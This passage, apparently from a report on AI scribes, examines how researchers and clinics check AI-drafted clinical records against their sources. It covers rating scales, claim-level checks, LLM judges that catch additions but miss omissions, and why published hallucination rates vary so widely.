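A scratch note also reflects a clinician's judgement. Augnito's argument works best for a transcript, whose everyday language still has to be interpreted. The therapist who wrote "anxious" had watched the child, considered what the behaviour meant and chosen a word that described it without diagnosing it. A model that replaces the word overrides that interpretation.

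The lenient judge might miss the change from "anxious" to "has anxiety". Its instructions allow a synonym or a "terminology upgrade" but reject a diagnosis that is neither stated nor inferable from the symptoms. The verdict would therefore depend on whether the judge treats "has anxiety" as a diagnosis or as a more professional way of writing "anxious". The therapist recognized the error because they knew why the note said only "anxious".

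## Checking a record against its source

A therapist can spot a change like "has anxiety" from memory, but anyone else needs a method for checking whether a record is faithful. In many studies, a clinician reads the record and scores its quality on a rating scale. This is quick but can miss invented content completely. Checking the record one claim at a time takes longer but shows which statements lack support, and programs can now do much of that work.

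### Rating the whole record

One widely used scale is the nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). A reader scores a note from 1 to 5 on whether it is up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized (it reflects an understanding of the patient) and internally consistent. Stetson and colleagues tested it on hospital admission notes in 2012, long before language models were used to write such notes.

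Only one of the nine items, accuracy, directly measures whether the record is true, so an invention barely affects the average. Suppose a rater lowers accuracy from 5 to 3 because of an invented examination finding. The average falls by 0.22. But the finding also makes the record look more thorough, and better organized if it fills an empty heading. If the scores for thoroughness and organization each rise by one point, the average doesn't change. A rater who hasn't seen the source may not lower the accuracy score at all.

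In the KidsAbility study, Amenyo and colleagues used a shortened version with five criteria, none of which measured accuracy. Four experienced clinicians scored the same 432 records without knowing who or what had written them. Each criterion was worth 1 to 3 points, so totals ran from 5 to 15.

| Records (108 of each kind) | Average total |
|---|---|
| Written by hand | 11.49 |
| Copilot, edited by a therapist | 12.83 |
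| KAUWbot, unedited | 12.66 |
| KAUWbot, edited by a therapist | 13.12 |

The differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.45), and Amenyo and colleagues conclude that the records were of comparable quality. But their test was weak, because it reduced 1,728 ratings to 16 averages, one for each clinician and kind of record, and didn't account for some clinicians rating more harshly than others. All four clinicians gave both kinds of edited AI records a higher average than the handwritten ones, so their preference may well be real. Much of the gap comes from one clinician, who gave the handwritten records an average of only 8.19.

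Neither reading is evidence about faithfulness. Amenyo and colleagues describe giving the raters each record with a scoring sheet, and don't mention the scratch notes. Without the notes, a rater can't tell that a model supplied the purpose of a visit, and the purpose makes the record look more complete. The scale also has no item for accuracy, so correcting a mistake would have little effect on the score. This is consistent with the results for KAUWbot, whose edited records scored only 0.46 points above its unedited ones even though therapists edited the drafts partly to correct mistakes.

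Raters can do better when they have the source. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues used 97 recordings of real outpatient visits from the database of Suki, a company that sells an AI scribe. All the researchers had commercial ties to Suki. For each visit, the scribe wrote one note, and a physician who hadn't been there wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two clinicians rated both notes without knowing which was which and could consult the recording and transcript. The study's version of the PDQI-9 kept the accuracy item and added a yes-or-no question about hallucination.

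| | Physician's note | Scribe's note |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a hallucination | 20% | 31% |
| Accurate (out of 5) | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Thorough | 3.80 | 4.22 |
| Organized | 4.01 | 4.19 |
| Succinct | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| Average of all scores | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| Preferred overall | 39% | 47% |

The scribe's notes contained hallucinations about 50% more often than the physicians' notes, but their average score was only 0.05 points lower, and raters preferred them more often. A hospital that looked only at average scores or preferences would have missed the higher hallucination rate.

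The preferences also varied a lot. One obstetrics rater preferred the physician's note 88% of the time, while one cardiology rater preferred the scribe's 70% of the time. A single physician wrote all the comparison notes in each specialty, so part of the variation probably reflects how well that physician writes. The 20% for physicians is surprisingly high, and memory can't explain it because none of them had attended the visits.

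Palm and colleagues cite several earlier studies as precedents for using the PDQI-9 in new settings. In the title of one of these, from 2017, Walker and colleagues concluded that the score "is not useful" for evaluating human scribes' notes in emergency medicine.

### Checking one claim at a time

A checker who wants to know which statements lack support can go through the record as follows:

1. Split the record into claims, each a single statement that can be true or false on its own.
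2. For each claim, find the passages in the source that bear on it.
3. Label the claim supported if the source states it in any wording, inferable if the source gives adequate grounds for it, contradicted if the source conflicts with it, and unsupported if none of these applies.
4. Work out the unsupported share, U = unsupported claims ÷ all claims. Contradicted claims count as unsupported here, because the source doesn't back them either.

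Copilot's record of the drinking cup splits into 22 claims:

| Heading | Claims | Supported | Inferable | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Objective | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Assessment | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Plan | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 15 | 4 | 3 |

The unsupported claims are that the school team is already working on the student's independence, that the summer visit is meant to assess progress, and that the visit is meant to explain the difference between home and school. U is therefore 3 out of 22, or about 14%. Nothing in the record contradicts the scratch note. The recommendation to practise over the summer is one of the inferable claims, since the therapist wrote only that the student would benefit from it.

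Another careful checker could get a different figure from the same record. Treating the two purposes of the visit as one claim gives 2 out of 21, or about 10%. Checking whole bullet points instead of single claims gives 2 out of 11, or 18%. Two values of U are comparable only if the checkers split the records the same way and accepted the same kinds of inference.

The Objective heading gets a perfect score even though Copilot filed the caregiver's report there. To catch the misfiling, the checker has to treat the heading as part of the claim. The scratch note doesn't support "the therapist observed that the student has practised at home once or twice". The Assessment reads as if the therapist found that the student has difficulty drinking at school, which the note doesn't support either. Counting both claims as unsupported raises U to 5 out of 22, or 23%.

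U gives every claim the same weight, so an invented allergy counts the same as an invented reason for a visit. Padding the record also lowers U. If Copilot had repeated ten supported facts elsewhere in the record, U would have dropped to 3 out of 32, or about 9%, with the same faults still present. Anyone who reports U should therefore also report the number and severity of unsupported claims.

Omissions don't affect U. Copilot left out the telephone call to the caregiver, so the record has no claim about it to check. Finding the omission requires reversing the procedure by splitting the scratch note into claims and looking for each one in the record.

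### Automating the check

Researchers automated parts of this procedure before today's models existed. Entailment metrics use a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. SummaC, by Laban and colleagues (2022), applies such a model to pairs of sentences, one from the source and one from the summary. Question-answering metrics such as QuestEval, by Scialom and colleagues (2021), generate questions and compare the answers found in the two texts. For example, the question of why the therapist will visit in the summer has an answer in Copilot's record but not in the scratch note. FActScore, by Min and colleagues (2023), splits a text into single facts and calculates the share that a reference supports. Its main test used biographies, with Wikipedia as the reference.

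Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a system of this last kind for hospital records. It checks a text about a patient against the other notes in the patient's chart. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrites the text as simple statements, and does the same with every note in the chart to produce a store of facts. For each statement, a search program retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts, based on similar meaning and similar wording, and another model ranks them. Llama then acts as an LLM judge. It sees the statement and the retrieved facts, along with when and by whom each was written, and chooses one of three labels:

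- Supported means that the chart fully backs the statement.
- Not Supported means that the chart contradicts the statement or backs only part of it.
- Not Addressed means that the chart doesn't mention it.

In one example, a model summarized the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split the summary into 30 statements and labelled 27 of them Supported. Another statement attributed his being put on a breathing tube to worsening septic shock, but the nurses had written that it was for a procedure. This is the kind of causality error that Asgari and colleagues describe. VeriFact labelled the statement Not Supported and explained why. It labelled another statement, that he had arrived with vomiting, Not Addressed.

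To test the system, the researchers took the charts of 100 patients. Each chart had a summary of the hospital stay by the patient's own clinicians, and Llama wrote a second one from the notes. Three clinicians, from a group of 25, labelled each of the 13,290 statements in these summaries. This took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label, which explains why few hospitals could check records this way by hand. (The final version of the dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 statements.)

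On Llama's summaries, VeriFact's best configuration matched the clinicians' majority label 92.7% of the time. The version published in the journal *NEJM AI* reached 93.2%, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*. Clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time, and Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician.

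That comparison makes VeriFact look better than it should, because the 92.7% is for whole sentences and the 88.5% is for single claims. On single claims, VeriFact scored 88.8%, practically the same as the clinicians. VeriFact also had an easier standard to match, because a majority vote removes some of the individual mistakes that lower agreement between two clinicians. Most statements in these summaries were supported, so even a checker that accepted nearly everything would have agreed with the clinicians most of the time.

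The clinicians often disagreed about which statements were unsupported. When at least one of the three chose Not Supported, they agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. After a correction for chance, their agreement was between 0.00 and 0.09, where 0 is what guessing would produce. These figures understate overall agreement because they exclude every statement that all three accepted. Even so, two reviewers would probably produce quite different lists of unsupported claims.

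Splitting the text can introduce new errors. One summary stated that several tests, including scans and a heart ultrasound, showed no sign of heart or lung disease, an infected heart valve or an infection around the eye. Llama turned part of this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which makes no medical sense. When the researchers cut the clinicians' own summaries into sentences, 19.8% of the results were fragments, instructions, questions or other statements that nobody could label true or false. Having Llama rewrite them reduced this to 0.4%. However, some of those questions expressed a clinician's doubt. A splitter that must turn "?ulcer" into a statement could remove that doubt before checking begins, so a checker of brief notes should be able to keep questions as questions.

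VeriFact's search step matters less for a scratch note, because a judge can read the whole note at once. With hospital charts, the number of retrieved facts affected accuracy more than any other setting, and 50 may still have been too few. The chart could help a judge check facts that the therapist saw no need to write down, such as the child's sex or a known allergy. But it can't confirm what happened at Tuesday's lunch if the record under review is the first document to describe it. Chung and colleagues point out that VeriFact treats everything in the chart as true, so an old mistake there could make a new one look well supported.

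### Clinicians' notes as the answer key

Another common method is to compare a model's note with a clinician's note on the same consultation and count the differences as errors. This only works if the clinician's note is faithful. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their scribe audit, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 such reference notes against the transcripts. The notes came from two public collections of simulated British and American consultations.

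All 98 notes departed from their transcripts in at least one way that could affect how a reader understands or treats the patient. The British notes had an average of 10.7 such discrepancies and the American ones 7.1:

| Material discrepancies | British (53 notes) | American (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 310 | 185 |
| Error | 139 | 57 |
| Unsupported statement | 60 | 42 |
| Doubt written as certainty | 57 | 36 |
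| Total | 566 | 320 |

In one consultation, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis in the note. Overstated certainty and unsupported statements together occur about twice per note, so people make these errors too.

A strict language model audited the notes, and no panel of clinicians reviewed all of its findings. The British notes were also meant to be terse, which inflates the number of missing facts. Even after a model repaired the notes, 17 of the 98 failed the strictest check. The number of discrepancies per note is more informative than the 100% failure rate, because almost any long document will fail a strict enough test at least once.

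This method would lower a model's score for correctly including something the clinician left out, and raise it for repeating the clinician's overconfident diagnosis. Comparison with handwritten records has the same problem at a centre like KidsAbility, where therapists write partly from memory. If someone keeps the scratch note, it is a better standard for faithfulness.

### What LLM judges miss

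Developers now often skip the splitting and retrieval and ask a model to read the source and the record, then report any errors. Fox and colleagues tested how well this works on 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one planted error. They started from the repaired reference notes and from others based on consultations they had written themselves. The main evaluation used 495 pairs. In 293 of these the copy lacks a fact, and in 202 it has something added or altered.

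The researchers tested eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT model. The versions differed in whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that nothing important was missing, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the researchers asked it once or eight times. The main measure was how often the judge scored the flawed copy below the clean one, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would give 0.50.

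The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, which is at best a little better than chance. A Gemini model showed the same pattern on two of the versions, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on additions and alterations but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

Fox and colleagues think omissions are harder to detect because a judge can look for an invented finding in the transcript, whereas a missing fact leaves nothing in the note to look up. Rewording the prompt barely helped. The company's own judge had an instruction that "omissions are NOT errors", and deleting that line made no improvement. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the score only from 0.52 to 0.56. More computing time for reasoning raised one version's score from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of pairs, but performance on added and altered content also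 improved, so the gap remained.

These scores also look better than a clinic's results would, because a clinic has to decide whether to flag a single note without a clean copy to compare it with. The version that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, too small a difference to be useful in practice. The researchers also ran it on a separate set of texts in which physicians had labelled wrong statements. It caught 51.3% of the faulty texts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. The judge had no source to check against in that test, so it could do better with the notes. Still, a score of 0.94 does not mean that a judge catches 94% of inventions.

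### Checking from a list of facts

The reverse check did help with omissions. In Fox and colleagues' version, one model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then decides whether each fact is in the note. On 151 held-out pairs, this scored 0.79 on omissions, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the best of the ordinary judges.

Judging each fact separately mattered more than having the list. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge a similar list but still asked for one overall score, its result rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. One missing fact among nearly forty hardly changes an overall score. Averaging the separate decisions into a percentage caused the same problem, since clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission covered 92.9%.

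A more elaborate version therefore grades each fact by importance and flags a note if any critical fact is missing. Fox and colleagues compared it with a single long prompt, written by an automatic optimizer, that tells one model to list the facts and then check them:

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
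| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the user sees | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

Both methods still miss most omissions. They do worst when the note mentions the fact a second time under another heading. In 57 such cases, the separate steps caught none and the single prompt caught four. The thresholds also didn't transfer to real scribe notes. Among notes where the scribe audit had confirmed no error, the separate steps flagged 22.4% and the single prompt 44.2%. Some of those flags may be correct, because the audit probably missed some omissions. Even so, a clinic would have to set its own thresholds before relying on either method.

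Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools and designed the method with separate steps. They have published the pairs, prompts and judgements, so others can check the results. One of the researchers, a physician, reviewed ten notes on which that method and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician sided with the new method every time, without knowing which judgement came from which.

These findings are fairly encouraging for brief notes. A model has to extract a list of facts from a transcript, but a bulleted scratch note is nearly a list of facts already. The drinking-cup note has far fewer facts than the 39 or so that the method extracted from a typical transcript, so checking each one would take little work. Additions should also be the larger problem when a model expands brief notes, and they are the errors that ordinary judges detect best.

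The list of facts can't replace the check for additions, though, because a record can include every listed fact and still contain an invented finding. The separate-steps method scored only 0.66 on added and altered content, below all eight ordinary judges. A full check has to compare the record with the notes to find unsupported claims, and the notes with the record to find omissions.

### Claims that only the author can settle

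A checker that does all this well may flag the two purposes of the summer visit, but it can't determine from the scratch note whether the therapist had those purposes in mind and didn't write them down. A better judge or a stricter prompt wouldn't help, because that information is in the therapist's memory.

Transcripts have this problem to a lesser degree. A clinician may notice a limp and never mention it aloud, but much of a consultation is in the recording. A scratch note, by design, leaves out most of what its author knows. Chung and colleagues allow for missing information in VeriFact, where Not Addressed can mean either that a model invented the statement or that a clinician is adding something new to the chart. Missing information also affected their results, because the hospital clinicians had drawn on bedside conversations and on notes from other departments that weren't in the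 dataset. VeriFact agreed with the majority label on 88.8% of single claims in the summaries that Llama wrote, using all three labels. On the clinicians' summaries, it agreed on only 79.2%, even after the researchers merged the two negative labels.

When a claim is flagged in a record made from brief notes, the person who wrote the notes therefore has to say whether it is true, for example whether they planned the visit for the reason given. They have to answer while they still remember, which could mean within hours for a therapist who sees several children a day. If they confirm the claim, adding it to the notes would make the record faithful as well as true on that point.

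Checking the draft before anyone edits it means that any unsupported claim came from the model. If a therapist first corrects the draft from memory, the checker will flag the therapist's additions along with the model's inventions and cannot tell them apart. Chung and colleagues expect VeriFact to be less accurate on edited drafts for this reason.

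## Why published error rates differ so much

Published error rates for AI scribes range from about 1% to 70%. Fox and colleagues report that NHS England tells organizations to obtain a supplier's error rate before adopting a scribe, but gives no standard way to calculate it. The rates below come from the five studies that provide most of the evidence on scribes.

| Study | Source and sample | System tested | Who judged | Main result | Who ran it |
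|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues, 2025 | Transcripts, mostly of acted British consultations; 450 notes | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Two doctors per note, then a senior clinician | 1.47% of note sentences hallucinated; 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted | Tortus AI, a scribe vendor |
| Biro, 2025 | Scripts of 11 real visits, read aloud; 44 drafts | Two products, before August 2024 | The residents who had read the doctor's lines | Errors in 70% of drafts | A hospital group's research institute |
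| Anderson and colleagues, 2025 | Recordings of 14 simulated visits; 70 notes | Five products, December 2024 to February 2025 | Graders with a checklist for each case | 26.3% of key elements missing or wrong | University and hospital researchers |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2026 | Real visits; 356 drafts | One product, July to August 2024 | The physician who saw the patient | 94.7% of drafts free of significant errors | The health system trying the product |
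| Fox and colleagues, 2026 | Audio or transcripts of 142 acted or scripted consultations; 565 notes | Three products, June and August 2026 | Language models, with clinicians checking samples | At least one upheld error in 31.3% of notes | Composo, which sells evaluation tools |

The table can't show whether scribes are improving, because most of the differences between its error rates come from what the researchers counted and how they defined an error. The oldest system has the lowest rate, and the newest products have one of the higher ones.

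### Sentences, notes and checklists

Someone who relies on a record wants to know whether it contains an error, and a rate per sentence doesn't directly show that. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the share of notes with at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of sentences. That is about 26% for a note of 20 sentences and 35% for one of 29, the average length in that study.

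Errors aren't independent, though. A scribe that gets a diagnosis wrong may base a wrong plan on it, and every note written with a poor prompt shares the same weakness. In one of the 18 set-ups that Asgari and colleagues tried, the model listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from its list. The 25 notes from that set-up contained 54 of the study's 191 hallucinations, while 25 notes from another set-up contained only three. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors affects fewer notes, so the real share of affected notes is probably below 35%.

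The scribe audit's 618 findings, for example, were bunched in only 31.3% of the notes, and one note had 18. At an average of 1.09 per note, they would have reached about 67% of the notes if scattered at random. Much of this gap arises because several searches often found the same error, but even the estimated 265 distinct errors would have reached about 37% of the notes if scattered at random.

Units can also distort a comparison within a single study. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, doctors found about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations per note, a ninefold difference. The omission percentage is only a little more than twice the hallucination percentage because omissions were counted as a share of transcript sentences and hallucinations as a share of note sentences, and the transcripts were nearly four times as long as the notes.

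The 1.47% is also an average over experiments with very different purposes, a mixture no clinic would use. In one, clinicians wrote the notes themselves. Another tested whether the model could repair a faulty note in a second pass.

Anderson and colleagues used a checklist of each case's key elements, such as a medicine or an examination finding, compiled by clinical experts. Graders marked each element as correct, missing, wrong or partly correct. This works well for omissions, because the list contains everything that should be there, but less well for inventions, since a made-up finding may not match anything on the list. Outright false entries affected 0.9% to 6.9% of elements, depending on the product. The 26.3% therefore mostly measures what scribes leave out, so it is a poor guide to what a model adds to a scratch note.

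### Where reviewers set the bar

The Biro and Taylor studies both used drafts as the unit of measurement and tested products from around 2024. But one found errors in 70% of drafts, while the other reported that 94.7% had no significant errors.

The second figure excludes only drafts with an error that the physician rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for potential harm. Physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts, so the same survey could be used to report an error rate of 5% or 32%. Even 32% may be too low, because every hallucination in the study's count has a severity of at least 1. Errors rated 0, such as the invented advice on substance abuse, seem to have been counted as no concern.

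The reviewers also differed. Biro's residents had just read the doctor's part from a script. Taylor's physicians were volunteers and early adopters of the technology, and they typically reviewed a draft about four hours after the visit. Most reviewed fewer than the 20 drafts requested. These differences could easily have lowered the number of errors Taylor's physicians reported, though we can't tell from the study by how much.

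Satisfaction scales leave even more room for interpretation. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians rated 494 of their own AI-drafted notes for accuracy on a five-point scale, with the absence of hallucinations given as an example of accuracy. Ratings of 4 and 5 counted as favourable, and 86.6% of the notes received one of these, but only 40.5% received a 5. A clinician who noticed one small invention in an otherwise good note could reasonably have given it a 4, which would have counted as favourable.

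### The same 1,295 errors under two instructions

These comparisons differ in products, patients and reviewers. Fox and colleagues isolated the effect of the review standard by having a model judge the same proposed errors twice.

They drew 115 whole notes from their audit, with all 1,295 errors that the search stage had proposed in them and rated important enough to review. In the main audit, Claude Opus 5 had judged each proposed error under a strict instruction to refute any that was at all defensible as a paraphrase, a documentation convention, a justified inference or something clinically immaterial. The instruction ended with "Default to REFUTED if you are uncertain."

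In the experiment, the same model judged the same errors again with the same notes, transcripts and settings. This time its instructions were to act like someone reading a note before signing it off, and to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

| Review standard | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one | Upheld errors per note |
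|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 2.0 |
| Both, with a third model settling splits | 10.3% | 27.8% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient towards proposed errors | 79.0% | 96.5% | 8.9 |

("Lenient" here means quick to accept that something is an error, so the lenient reviewer is the one that finds most fault with the scribes.)

Changing the instruction raised the share of errors upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Claude changed its verdict on 902 errors, always from refuted to upheld. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker to the strict review raised the share by only one percentage point, which could be chance. Using GPT-5.5 instead of Claude as the only strict reviewer had a larger effect, doubling the share of notes flagged.

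Neither end of the range is the true rate. The strict review probably rejected some genuine errors. The two clinicians' samples included 13 errors that it had rejected and the models had rated as important, and the clinicians accepted all 13 as genuine. But when one of those clinicians, an author of the audit, looked at ten rejected omissions, they called eight of the rejections fair and couldn't judge the other two. The lenient reviewer made a single pass, and nobody checked its additional findings against an outside standard. It also judged only errors that the search stage had proposed, so any error the search missed is in neither figure.

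The lenient question seems closer to the one a clinician faces, which is whether the note is fit to enter the record. The strict question suits auditors who want to publish only errors they can defend. A reviewer applying the strict question could accept the purpose that Copilot gave the summer visit as a justified inference, but a therapist who had planned the visit for another reason would want it corrected.

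### What strict review throws out

The strict standard reduces some kinds of error more than others. In the full audit, the reviewers upheld 24.6% of proposed fabrications but only 4.5% of proposed cases of hardened certainty, where a scribe wrote a plan or possibility as done or definite. Whether a note overstates a plan is often arguable, and the reviewers were instructed to decide arguable cases in the scribe's favour. If they had upheld hardened certainty as often as fabrication, the search for it would have produced about 136 findings instead of 25.

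Some of the difference may arise because the search for statements made more certain than in the notes turned up weaker cases. However, the lenient reviewer upheld at least 63% of the errors in every category with enough cases to measure. The rate changed most for text under the wrong heading, where strict review upheld 4.3% of the errors in the sample and lenient review upheld 88.5%.

This matters for brief notes because KidsAbility's therapists encountered, among other faults, tentative statements rewritten as certain and reports recorded as direct observations. A strict audit of their records could produce a reassuringly low error rate by excluding most errors of both kinds.

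Studies also differ in what they count as an omission. Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5 examine 40 omissions that the reviewers had rejected. Most of the rejections concerned whether the fact was important or belonged in that kind of note, but ten involved facts that appeared elsewhere in the note. Other researchers count a fact as missing if it isn't under the heading where a reader would look for it. They would count an allergy mentioned only in a paragraph of history as an omission, while those reviewers would not. The one-in-four share is uncertain, since an earlier check of 15 rejected omissions found no such cases.

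### Software and clinicians on the same notes

A study by Bergman and colleagues (2026), all affiliated with the company whose scribe they tested, shows a similar gap between automated and human review. It compared the scribe's notes with clinicians' notes on 385 consultations in five countries. According to Fox and colleagues, a calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the scribe's notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

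The clinicians may have missed errors, or the software may have flagged things that don't matter. Adding more clinicians wouldn't necessarily settle which. In a related study by members of the same team, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Publishing both figures was right, because either one alone would have misled buyers about the precision of the result. Augnito's revised definition of hallucination had an effect of about the same size, cutting the share of claims flagged from 35.2% to 9.1%.

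Changes in the judging software can also look like changes in the scribes. An earlier version of Fox and colleagues' review panel, which used older models, upheld 37.3% of the errors proposed in a pilot, compared with 10.5% in the final audit. The notes, the search and the make-up of the panel changed too, so the drop can't be attributed to the newer models alone. But a vendor that upgrades its judge between two annual reports could announce a large improvement even if its scribe hasn't changed.

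### Products and consultations

Some of the variation reflects real differences between products. Among the five that Anderson and colleagues tested, the share of key elements missing or wrong ranged from 16.7% to 46.1%, with a free product doing worst. All five got the same element right only 35.8% of the time. A clinic therefore can't assume that an average for "AI scribes" applies to the one it has bought.

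Rankings are less stable than they look. In the scribe audit, 21.3% of scribe A's notes had an upheld error, compared with 40.4% for scribe B and 42.3% for scribe C, but scribe A worked from written transcripts while the other two worked from audio. When the lenient reviewer judged the sample, B and C changed places, and the gap between the best and worst products, measured by the share of proposed errors upheld, shrank from 4.5-fold to 1.2-fold.

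Error rates depended more on the consultations than on the product. With the same three scribes and the same strict review, the share of notes with an error was 43.4% for the recorded British consultations and 28.3% for the American ones. It was 13.5% for a small set of scenarios by a writer who didn't know about the planted documentation traps. A vendor that tests its product on short, tidy scripts could honestly report a low rate.

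Other tasks have produced even lower rates. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 study in which physicians found hallucinations in two of 100 clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a 2025 study with one confabulation in 50 notes drafted with help from a small Llama 3 model. Both rates are 2%, although Gemini 2.5 Pro is a far more capable model. Because the tasks and reviewers differed, the matching rates don't show that the models are equally reliable, and a low rate alone is weak evidence about a model. Omissions were much more common in both studies, at 25% and 12%.

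### Questions to ask of a quoted rate

A buyer can learn more from how a vendor produced a rate than from the rate itself. These questions would expose most of the differences described above:

- What is it a percentage of? A company could truthfully describe the results of Asgari and colleagues as "98.5% of sentences free of hallucinations" or as "a hallucination for every two or three notes".
- Which errors did the count exclude? Fox and colleagues mention a vendor whose 90.2% score for captured information treats a missing fact as a defect only if it is major or critical.
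- What did the reviewers have in front of them, and what instructions did they follow? A vendor that used a language model as the judge should be able to show its prompt and verdicts.
- Which version did they test, on whose consultations, and how many? The 115-note sample gave a rate of 27.8% with a 95% confidence interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. A test of that size can't separate two products that are ten points apart.
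- How did notes by people score under the same review? Asgari and colleagues point out that their best set-ups made fewer errors than an earlier study had found in human notes, but different reviewers produced those figures. In their own experiment with clinicians' notes, the clinicians had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model. In the test of Suki's scribe, reviewers flagged hallucinations in 31% of its notes, but also in 20% of the physicians'.

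A clinic can also run its own test with the prompts and software that Fox and colleagues have released. Their search and review of all 565 notes cost about $530 in model fees. The clinic would need permission to send complete transcripts and notes to two AI companies, and that may be harder to get than the funding.

None of these rates comes from expanding brief notes, because in all five main studies the scribe or model worked from a conversation or its transcript. KidsAbility's therapists did begin with scratch notes, but the raters scored qualities such as clarity and completeness, not faithfulness. The closest available figure comes from Copilot's drinking-cup record, where the scratch note doesn't support 14% to 23% of the claims, but this is a single record that the researchers chose as an illustration.

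Adjusting a scribe's error rate wouldn't give a reliable rate for brief notes, because nobody has measured how much the rate changes when the source shrinks from a hundred sentences to a dozen fragments. A useful study would keep the scratch notes, check every claim in the unedited drafts, have the therapists promptly judge the flagged claims, and report both the share of claims that are unsupported and the share of records that contain one. Reviewers would also need to be told to count a tentative plan written as a firm one, or a report filed in the wrong place, as an error even when someone could defend it.

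## Why reviewers miss fabricated content in fluent text

Clinics expect whoever signs a record to read and correct the draft first. Most of the error rates above describe unreviewed drafts, so the number of errors that reach the record depends on how well people check them. Clinicians catch some errors in drafts about their own patients. But when researchers planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages and had physicians handle them as ordinary work, the physicians missed the mistakes in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

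### How a gap disappears

Anyone reading the scratch note about the drinking cup can see that it mentions a summer visit without giving a reason, so a colleague who wanted the reason would know to ask. Copilot's version is a complete sentence that is half right, and its wording doesn't show which information came from the therapist and which the model added.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *CARE*, a study of a system that flags errors in medical summaries. At the end of a simulated visit, the doctor orders two medicines and tells the patient that "the nurse will come in and she'll see you soon". Llama 3.3 wrote in its summary that the nurse will come in to review the patient's medications and explain how to take them. Because nurses often do this, the doctor would have to remember not having said it to catch the addition.

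A draft also reverses the usual order of work. Clinicians who write a note themselves recall a fact before writing it down, but when they review a draft, they read the statement first and then have to decide whether anything contradicts it. They usually find nothing that contradicts a plausible statement. Models fill gaps with what such records normally contain, which is also what experienced readers expect to find, so the inventions are harder to notice.

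Text that is partly right may be especially persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions on their own, then look at a model's answer with its cited sources and decide whether to change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But physicians sometimes started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the model. In those cases, physicians who thought that none of the citations supported the model kept their own answer 23 out of 25 times, while those who thought at least one citation supported it kept theirs only 8 out of 23 times.

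The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so those already inclined to favor the model may have been more lenient with its sources. The study also concerned medical questions, not records. Still, a genuine phrase from the scratch note could similarly make an invented detail in the same sentence more believable.

### Easy reading and judged truth

When a model expands notes, it removes the shorthand, odd wording and blanks that slow a reader down. Processing fluency, the psychologists' term for how easily someone takes in information, affects what people believe. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the easily read statements true. But the experiment varied the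 legibility of print and used facts that few readers would know, so its result may not apply to a therapist reading about a child they met that morning.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) had people judge answers written by language models. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. A record is longer than its scratch note, so its length could raise reviewers' confidence in the same way. However, the participants were judging answers to questions and had no notes to compare them with.

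*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language leads clinicians to accept too much, but notes that the studies it identified didn't test this directly. Raters preferred Suki's notes despite their extra hallucinations, which is consistent with this explanation, but they may have liked the notes for their thoroughness. For now, the claim that fluent writing makes fabrications in records harder to notice is extrapolated from other kinds of text.

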